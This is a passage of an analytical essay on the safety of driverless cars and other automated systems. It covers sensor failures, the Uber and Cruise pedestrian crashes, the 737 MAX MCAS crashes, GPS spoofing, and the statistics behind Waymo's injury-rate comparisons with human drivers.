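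On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather restrictions to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain and relied on virtual inputs to make up for what the sensors could not measure.

It failed within weeks, when storms hit Atlanta on 20 May and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that Waymo then suspended its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been on hold since late April, after floodwater swept an empty car into a creek. Waymo told AJC (2026), an Atlanta news outlet, that the flooding had come before any flash flood advisory, and that such alerts are only one of the inputs it uses to monitor the weather. It did not answer a question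 about what its cars would do if a road flooded because of a burst water main, for which no weather service would issue a warning.

A passenger told AJC that her Waymo taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. If her account is right, the manoeuvre meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition took it into the floodwater. A safe stop depends on the same sensors as the rest of the trip, so it is a weak fallback when those sensors miss or misread a hazard.

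Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, that it was still developing a final remedy. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it required the company to file an amended report describing that remedy. Until the remedy is ready, the main safeguard is the limit that Waymo's staff set in advance on where and when the cars may drive.

### Braking for objects that are not there

A system can also react to something that does not exist. Drivers call the result phantom braking, and Cummings argued that it was the largest problem in an analysis of driverless-car crashes in California in 2023. She attributed 50% of the crashes to possible false detections, 33% to mistakes after unexpected actions by others, 10% to missed detections and 7% to planning mistakes. These figures date from an early period, when Cruise was still operating in San Francisco.

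In the crashes that Cummings counts as possible false detections, a driverless car braked hard and another vehicle hit it from behind. She notes that rear-end collisions make up only about 30% of crashes involving human drivers. She thinks shadows or a low sun may have caused the braking, but accepts that nobody knows.

A rear-end collision does not show that an autonomous car braked for nothing. The car may have stopped for a pedestrian whom the driver behind could not see, or for a yellow light that the driver behind expected it to run. It may already have been standing still when a driver looking at a phone hit it. Investigators can rarely tell what happened from a description of the collision alone, because they need to know what the software had detected and whether it was really there.

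The comparison with human drivers is also weaker than it looks, because it uses shares of crashes, not crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. A driverless fleet that never brakes falsely covers the same distance and is also hit from behind 30 times, but has only 30 other crashes instead of 70. Rear-end strikes then make up half of its crashes, the figure Cummings found worrying. Careful driving could therefore produce the same pattern as braking for hallucinated obstacles. Reporting rules may distort the comparison further, since companies must report minor bumps that private drivers often settle between themselves.

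Cummings could fairly reply that phantom braking is well documented in Teslas, so it would be surprising if driverless cars were free of it. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed a four-year investigation of 695,000 Teslas, lists about 25,900 incidents but no crashes or injuries. Cummings writes that NHTSA began investigating phantom braking because of several deaths and serious injuries, but the file she cites, EA22-002, covers a different investigation, into Tesla's Autopilot.

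The problem also seems to have become less common. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives 300 reports when the investigation opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first part of 2026. Tesla released software updates aimed at the braking in early 2022. Owners may also have tired of reporting it, but such a large fall makes it hard to accept Cummings's view that there are no known solutions, unless a solution has to prevent every case. The Brake Report, a trade publication, notes that the decline also coincided with Tesla's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but this explanation is less convincing because the move began in mid-2021, months before complaints led NHTSA to open the case.

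These Teslas had drivers who could press the accelerator when the car slowed for no reason, so their record doesn't carry over directly to driverless taxis. It shows, though, that unnecessary braking can happen thousands of times without causing a crash. Crash counts are therefore a poor measure of false detections, because they leave out nearly all the harmless ones. Counting every rear-end strike as a possible false detection also includes many cars that braked for good reason. The 50% is best read as a rough ceiling on the share of the 2023 crashes that began with a false detection, and the true share could be far lower.

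Reducing false braking can also make a car less safe. If engineers raise the amount of evidence the software needs before it brakes, it will brake for fewer shadows but may also brake for fewer real vehicles in haze. In a July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for details of every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, along with any effect on missed detections.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

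False readings had far worse consequences in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, which can make the wing stall and lose much of its lift. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so acting on bad readings is also a danger in systems that don't use machine learning.

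Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The false reading caused MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, to push the nose down repeatedly as if the plane were stalling. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. The cockpit should have displayed a warning that the two sensors disagreed, but Boeing's software had mistakenly made the warning work only with an optional display that the airline had not bought.

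Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157 people. According to the preliminary report of Ethiopia's accident investigators, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. An airliner that has just taken off cannot plausibly be flying at 74.5 degrees to the air, so a simple check of that reading alone could have caught the error.

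Averaging would not have removed this error, because it was constant rather than random. In the redesign that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020, the software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, since two sensors can show that one of them is wrong but not which one. It also limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes too steep. Disabling MCAS is reasonable because pilots can fly an airliner without it, but a driverless car that shut down its perception system whenever two sensors disagreed would have to stop.

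### Jammed and faked satellite signals

Satellite navigation signals are so weak by the time they reach the ground that a small transmitter can drown them out. This is jamming, and it leaves the receiver with no position. In spoofing, the transmitter imitates the satellite signals, and the receiver calculates a position that is wrong but looks normal. Spoofing is usually more dangerous than jamming because a wrong position is harder to notice than a missing one.

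GPS interference has become routine in parts of the world. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and IATA, the airlines' trade association, reported in June 2025 that losses of GPS signal on aircraft rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Sweden's Transport Agency received 733 reports of interference in 2025 up to 28 August, compared with 55 in the whole of 2023. More diligent reporting by crews may explain some of the Swedish increase, but the rise is too steep for that to be the main explanation. EASA has warned that false positions can also trigger terrain alarms in the cockpit, with instructions to climb, when the aircraft is not close to the ground.

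Airliners cope because they have other ways to navigate and crews who can ignore a false alarm. A small drone has fewer options. It can estimate its position from its own accelerometers, but their errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of a produces a position error of ½at² after t seconds. If a is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The drone could also match camera images to a map, which works in daylight over distinctive ground but much less well at night or over water.

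Authentication helps against some spoofing. Europe's Galileo satellites now add a cryptographic code to their navigation messages so that a receiver can check that they came from Galileo. An attacker can still jam the signal, or record a genuine one and replay it slightly late, which shifts the calculated position without altering the message.

An attacker, unlike fog or floodwater, can look for the conditions a system handles worst, so the second premise is strongest where somebody wants the system to fail. Spoofing also weakens the fourth premise, that a human supervisor can tell when something is wrong. An operator who follows a drone as a dot on a map sees the position the drone reports, and can't tell if that position is false without another source of information.

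## Data that exist but are not brought together

In two of the best-documented crashes between self-driving cars and pedestrians, the sensors recorded enough data to prevent at least part of the harm, but the software did not connect the readings. Kostopoulos (2019), in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, divides the handling of data into creation, collection, organisation and use, and points out that collected data have no value until someone organises them for their purpose. Both crashes involved a failure of organisation, which better sensors would not fix.

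Related data can remain separate in several places. Two sensors on one car may each provide half of the information it needs. The software may no longer use something it recorded a second ago. A city office may have a record of a closed road that never reaches the car, and a company may have learned something from a crash that its competitors have not.

### How sensor fusion works

Before software can combine readings from several sensors, it has to put them on the same clock and in the same coordinates. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 0.7 metres in a twentieth of a second, so if the camera image is a twentieth of a second older than the lidar scan, the software will place the same kerb in two positions. Engineers also have to measure exactly where each sensor points, because an error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object 100 metres away by about 1.7 metres.

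The software then assigns each reading to an object. It usually predicts where each object it is already tracking should be and matches that prediction to the nearest new reading. If it merges two pedestrians walking close together, one of them disappears from its model of the scene. If it tracks one pedestrian first as one object and then as another, the second object has no record of the pedestrian's earlier movement.

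Once it has matched the readings, the software combines them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For two distance measurements x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the standard formula is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a radar measures the distance to an object as 50 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre, and a camera measures it as 55 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres. The radar gets four times the weight, so the combined estimate is 51 metres. Its typical error is about 0.9 metres, slightly better than the radar alone, provided that the errors are independent and both sensors measured the same object.

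Finally, the software labels the object and updates its track, the running record of where the object has been and how fast it is moving. The track carries over into the next cycle. Some newer systems use one neural network for most of these steps. It can detect objects from evidence that would be too faint in either sensor's data alone, but its mistakes are harder to trace.

### Errors that sensors share

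Suppose two sensors each miss 1 object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same object once in 1,000,000 objects. But if a tenth of one sensor's misses have a cause that also makes the other sensor miss, that alone produces 1 joint miss in 10,000 objects, a hundred times as many.

Improving the sensors separately would then barely reduce the rate of joint misses. Even if engineers eliminated every miss that the two sensors did not share, the rate would still be 1 in 10,000. A third sensor would help only if it kept working when the shared cause made the first two fail.

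A single cause can affect several sensors at once. A parked lorry can hide a child from every sensor on the roof, and heavy spray weakens both camera images and lidar returns. Software can also cause shared failures. If engineers trained the camera and lidar networks on the same labels, and the annotators overlooked people lying on the ground, both networks may fail to detect them.

The calculation also assumes that the car responds when either sensor detects an object. If the software requires both to detect it, the car will miss the object whenever either sensor does, or about 2 times in 1,000, which is worse than using a single sensor. Engineers may still choose that rule because it removes most false alarms. How much safety a second sensor adds therefore depends on how the software responds when only one sensor detects something.

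### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

The dispute over Tesla's decision to rely on cameras centres on disagreement between sensors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2021 that when radar and cameras disagree, the software has to rely on one of them, and that because cameras are much more precise, Tesla should improve them rather than combine the two. In 2025 he claimed that lidar and radar make a car less safe because they can disagree with the cameras. Supporters add that people drive by sight and that roads are built for human drivers. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can put them in millions of cars and collect far more training data.

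The best argument for combining cameras with lidar and radar, as Waymo does, is that these sensors fail for different reasons. Tesla's cars have several cameras, which protects them against a cracked lens but not against fog, which affects every camera at once and hardly affects radar. When different sensors disagree, the software can give the camera less weight in glare and the radar less weight near a metal bridge. It can also treat the disagreement as a warning, which a car with only cameras would not get, and slow down while the conflict lasts.

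The comparison with human drivers is weaker than it seems, because people, who drive by sight, crash in fog and low sun. A developer who wants to do better than people therefore has a reason to add a sensor that people lack. However, developers must calibrate extra sensors and match their data, and a badly designed system can lose information when combining the data.

Crash statistics cannot currently settle the dispute. Waymo's taxis and Tesla's cars also differ in their software, their roads and whether a driver is watching, so comparing their crash rates would not isolate the effect of the sensors. For a driverless car that has to operate in glare or fog, the argument for the multi-sensor design is stronger. The advantage may be small in clear daylight.

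### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo with a lidar, eight radars and a set of cameras, was testing Uber's driving software with an operator in the driver's seat. The victim, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the car's second-by-second records.

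| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
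| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's system reported no sensor failure. The radar estimated the woman's speed when it first detected her, but when the lidar picked her up 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no known speed. The same thing happened each time her label changed. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software stopped using an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. It then predicted a path from the new label, assuming that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was.

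The pedestrian was hard to label correctly, but the software did not need a correct label to work out where she was going. Two positions a second apart are enough for a rough estimate of an object's speed and direction, whatever the object is. The software was also not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although it could have predicted such a crossing from her movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

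The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The system was also designed not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the crash. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to about 17, if the brakes had taken effect at once.

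Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. This partly supports the claim that extra sensors cause trouble, but Uber later solved the problem by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing on a rule with Volvo. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

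That left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The software did not alert her when it began to hold back the brakes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react in time to prevent the crash. A person could therefore have resolved this case by recognizing what the software did not, that one woman was moving steadily across the road. The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

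Uber also had information that it did not use. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions. Uber trained operators to expect such crossings, but its software did not account for them. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It then ran a newer version on the sensor data from the crash. According to Uber, this version identified the pedestrian about 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The NTSB reports this result but did not reproduce it, and the new version included other changes, so it is unclear how much keeping the earlier positions helped. Still, the result suggests that the original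 sensor data were good enough for earlier braking and that human intervention was not the only possible remedy.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi waited at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to investigate the crash that followed. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from Exponent's redacted report and a law firm's review.

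After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. The Cruise software had been tracking her for about half a minute. It correctly predicted that she would clear the car's lane, and the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour as she did. Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The paths the software predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, but the software did not check whether those two might collide with each other.

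The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in full view of the Cruise car's camera. The Cruise car did not slow down, and its software then lost track of her and found her again only intermittently. She entered the car's lane about 21 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. It sent the command because something occupied the space ahead, not because it was tracking a pedestrian.

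The data available after the impact were incomplete but far from empty.

| Source | What it registered | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Little of the woman, because the car's own body blocked the view | Misjudged her position |
| Left side camera | Her feet and lower legs, until the car's final stop | Detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them |
| Collision detection | An impact | Classified it as a side impact |
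| Wheels | Slipping and spinning as her body resisted the car | Entered a degraded mode and slowed to a stop |
| Map | Failed to show that the car was already in the outermost lane | Looked for a lane further over |

The car moved again mainly because its software had labelled the collision a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over out of traffic instead of stopping where it was. The map error contributed, as Cruise acknowledges in its summary of Exponent's findings, because the car had no outer lane left to move into. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, set off again 0.05 seconds later and dragged the woman about 20 feet. The Autopian observes that it finally stopped because her body had caused technical faults, not because the software had recognised that she was there. Without those faults, it could have dragged her up to 100 feet.

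Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical". That is a reasonable defence of the failure to predict exactly where the Nissan would throw her, but a poor one of the car's second movement. Within three seconds, the car had captured a camera frame of a pedestrian being hit, lost track of her and detected an impact of its own. Koopman argues that it should therefore have stayed still until a remote worker had checked the scene. Such a rule would leave more cars blocking traffic after minor bumps, but that is a minor drawback when a car has probably hit a pedestrian.

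Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. This is the clearest case in which a person could have resolved a failure using data the car already had. At least some drivers would also have braked earlier, when the Nissan hit the woman. But the person would have had to be in the car or watching it continuously. According to Fortune (2024), remote staff in Arizona received a three-second video of the collision after the car had begun to pull over.

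Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's description, quoted by NHTSA, a car that hit a pedestrian low on the ground in its path could then try to pull over when it should not. This defect is narrower than a general inability to connect events.

### Where Cummings's account differs

Cummings writes that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds in advance and sped up anyway, and she uses this crash to argue that driverless cars cannot imagine what might happen next. But in Koopman's timeline, the software predicted 7.7 seconds before impact that the woman would cross the car's lane, which she did safely. Its collision checker predicted an imminent collision only 0.41 seconds before impact. Cummings is right that the car accelerated while the woman was in the crosswalk, which Koopman thinks may have broken California's rules of the road. Speeding up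 behind someone who is leaving the lane is a different error, though, from driving towards a crash that the software has already predicted.

Cummings also claims that the car "forgot" the woman because computer vision has no memory. Koopman too compares the car's behaviour to forgetting, and the description fits, but Cummings's explanation is too broad. The software had followed the woman for more than half a minute, so it did keep a record of her. It lost that record during a violent event and had no rule that a person who has just been hit must still be nearby. Engineers can write such a rule. Uber made a similar repair when it decided to keep an object's history after relabelling it.

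Her broader point still holds after these corrections. Exponent listed as a contributing factor the car's failure to anticipate that the woman might re-enter its lane. A rule about pedestrians who disappear after an impact would fix this case, but engineers would have to anticipate the next one or learn of it from a crash.

### Maps, closures and emergency instructions

Maps go out of date as roads change. Suppose 2% of a city's street segments change every month and a company refreshes its whole map once a month. On average, 1% of the segments on the map will be out of date. If the changes are scattered at random, a trip over 100 segments has a 63% chance of including at least one outdated segment. Most of these changes will be harmless, such as a new sign, but some will be closed lanes.

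When the sensors and the map disagree, the software has to choose which to follow. The map is probably right if a lorry is hiding a lane marking, but a row of cones across a mapped lane should take priority over the map. In August 2023 a Cruise car drove into wet concrete on a San Francisco street that a crew was repaving. A person would probably have stopped, since the cones, the workers and the look of the surface were all reasons to stop.

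Authorities often know about a closure before any car arrives, but it is difficult to get the notice from a road crew or permit office to the map company, the fleet operator and finally the vehicle, in a format that each can read. The US Department of Transportation has supported the Work Zone Data Exchange, a common format that agencies can use to publish closures for roadworks. The format does not help when nobody has entered the closure, for instance when a police officer blocks a street after a crash.

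Emergency instructions are harder still, because they may be a shout or a wave. Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control involved both kinds of information. A vehicle can also more easily handle a power cut that darkens a whole district's traffic lights, as in San Francisco in December 2025, if it is told about the outage from outside. A human driver can handle many of these cases on the spot by listening to an officer or noticing that all the lights are out.

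Human drivers do less well when the information they need is beyond their view. A driver cannot see a closure three streets ahead, but a networked car can receive notice of it and take another route. When one car in a fleet meets floodwater, the operator can warn all the others within seconds. Waymo had trouble in Atlanta when flooding came before any official advisory, so a better link to the weather service would not have helped, but a link between cars might have.

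More connections also give attackers more ways in. Kostopoulos describes how an enemy could falsify data during collection, training or labelling, or block access to them. A sensible precaution is to let outside messages make a car more cautious but not less. A false report that an open road is closed leads to a detour, whereas passengers may drown if a flooded road is falsely reported as open and the car doesn't check it with its own sensors.

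### Crash data that companies keep to themselves

In the Cruise crash, information was also not passed on between people. The remote workers, who were contractors, saw and heard the woman being hit, but Cruise's crisis team did not work out until early the next morning that the car had dragged her. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise briefed officials that day. Cruise planned to let a video show it, and nobody mentioned it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. The problem seems to have been one employee's home internet, according to Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford Law School.

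Other companies usually learn even less. US rules require companies to report crashes to NHTSA, but a report contains a short description instead of the full sensor record, and companies can ask to keep parts of it confidential. Cummings says that competition keeps companies from sharing what they learn, which will make learning from accidents slow and uneven. She contrasts this with commercial aviation, where she thinks shared accident reports were key to solving the problems that came with automation in the 1990s.

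Aviation has stronger institutions for sharing safety data. Under international rules, a state investigates a serious accident to prevent others, not to assign blame, and normally publishes its findings. In the United States, crews can report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976, so the industry can learn from errors that did not end in a crash. Car companies have no equally established equivalent and have reasons to resist one, because a detailed account of a failure could help a competitor or someone suing them.

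People do not always act on published findings in time. Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report on the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in November 2018, and regulators warned pilots about the faulty sensor readings, but the second crash followed in March 2019. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's discarded tracking history almost four years before the Cruise car lost track of a pedestrian. The two faults differed, but anyone who had read about Uber's had good reason to test what happened when tracking was interrupted.

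Written reports are also less useful to other companies, because each company's software is different and changes often. Recorded sensor data from a crash could help more. Uber replayed its own recording through new software to see what the car would have done. Another company could do the same after converting the data to suit its own sensors, or at least rebuild the scene in a simulator. A supervisor in the car could not supply this information, because another company holds it.

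## Test miles and simulation as evidence of safety

Gaps in training data and weaknesses in sensors explain how an autonomous system can fail, but not how often it will. A company that wants to run cars without a supervisor needs evidence that dangerous surprises are rare, or that its cars usually handle them without hurting anyone. To get that evidence, it can drive a very large number of miles and count the crashes, or test the software in simulated traffic.

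### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. Its true death rate may still be well above zero, because it may have been lucky. If deaths occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is

P(none) = e^(−λn)

The highest rate compatible with the record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that leaves a 5% chance of such luck. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives λn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, which is close to 3. The upper bound on the rate is therefore about

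λ = 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a fleet that has driven 3 million miles without a death has shown only that its death rate is probably below one per million miles. That limit is more than 80 times the American average.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

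The death rate has changed little since then. At NHTSA's estimates of about 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025, the requirement would be 250 million and 283 million miles, respectively. But fleets have grown much larger. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At that pace, they would cover 275 million miles in under a year and a half.

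Each death raises the requirement. The table uses the 2024 rate.

| Deaths observed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.20 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 646 million |

Measuring a rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. The margin of error on a count of x events is about 1.96/√x of the count, so a 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 events. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the 2013 death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many deaths, and a safer fleet would have to drive even farther.

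They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's mileage does not refute this, because the company built it up while running a driverless taxi service, after it had already decided to remove the driver.

Other developers have much less evidence. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, put Tesla's total at 380,000 unsupervised miles in July 2026. Even if Tesla had no injury crashes in those miles, the rule of three would allow a rate as high as 7.9 per million miles. That is more than double the 3.25 that Waymo uses as its human benchmark in Austin, where Tesla began its service.

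### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo updates its comparison with human drivers every few months. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) described the edition with data through September 2025, in which Waymo claimed about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The claim rose to 92% over 170 million miles and then, in Waymo (2026), to 94% over 220 million. In the latest edition, it is 95% over 271.3 million miles, driven through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

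| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. The figures count every crash in which a Waymo car in traffic hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

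The 95% reduction comes from a very small count. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same distance, and Waymo had about three. By the standard method for rare events, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could lie between about 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, Waymo had about 182 against an expected 1,023, which gives a much narrower range of roughly 79% to 85%. Neither range includes uncertainty in the human benchmark.

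The human benchmark is harder to establish. Waymo calculates it from police records and traffic data for the areas where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also assumes that 32% are never reported to the police, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

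The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or test cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This let them make a comparison with police-reported crashes involving human drivers without guessing how many crashes people leave unreported. They judged that about 22% would have been reported, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos, which drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

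Waymo's rate for these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate for injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The study is a preprint, and its judgements are subjective. But Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases as reportable, which tends to raise Waymo's rate, and they considered Waymo a possible or likely main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes.

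The two comparisons use very different human benchmarks for San Francisco. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27, or about 1.9 after correcting for unreported injuries. Most of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo gives extra weight to dense streets, where crashes are common, while Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's weighting is reasonable, since its cars drive mostly on such streets. But against a benchmark of 1.9, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco would be about 64% lower than the human rate, instead of 90% lower.

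### Objections to the comparison

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports some critics' objection that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Emergency braking can explain only part of the difference. According to Waymo, it roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes between vehicles, 96%, is at intersections. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, also compared Waymo's cars with recent models and found 90% fewer injury claims.

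A harder problem is that nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. With fewer people to hurt, the injury rate is lower even if the driving is no better. Airbag deployments provide a partial check because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries did.

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, close to the share that worried Cummings when she raised concerns about phantom braking. Yet Waymo has 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although the interval just includes no difference. The share seems high because Waymo has so few crashes of other kinds.

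A stricter comparison would use sober, attentive drivers. Waymo models such a driver in its simulations, but says that nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. Even if excluding drunk or inattentive driving halved the human rate of serious crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 90% lower. For injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, this is strong evidence against the fifth premise, that the risk without a direct supervisor is too high. The cars have remote assistance, so the record reflects the safety of the whole service, not just the software.

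### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The right benchmark would be how often human drivers are involved in fatal crashes, not the US death rate, because Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes and one death often involves two or more vehicles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, about one fatal crash would be expected in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. They found none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result.

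At the human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's category of serious injuries includes deaths, so no more than about three of its crashes can have been fatal. At least one was, in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. If that was the only one, the upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, below the human rate. With two, it would be 2.3, and the comparison would be inconclusive. A single fatal crash can therefore determine whether the record shows a lower rate than that of human drivers, even if another driver caused the crash.

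Late police reports could also change the count. Waymo uses them to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks a case as unknown if the report has not arrived in time. Three more serious-injury crashes would double its total from three to six, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

Waymo's figures for new cities are much weaker evidence than its overall figure. It reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, meaning its cars had no such crashes in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate of 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22.

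Small samples can also make a fleet look worse than it is. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that rate was based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. After 21 million miles there, Waymo reported an injury-crash rate 84% below the benchmark.

Waymo now serves 15 cities, according to Clubic, but its comparison covers only five areas and excludes freeways, and none of the cities in the data has much snow. Each extension beyond these conditions needs its own evidence, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for future locations or other companies. They could study only Waymo because no other operator publishes enough mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also criticizes the lack of a common measure. IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars have been safer on a limited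 scale, but he says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

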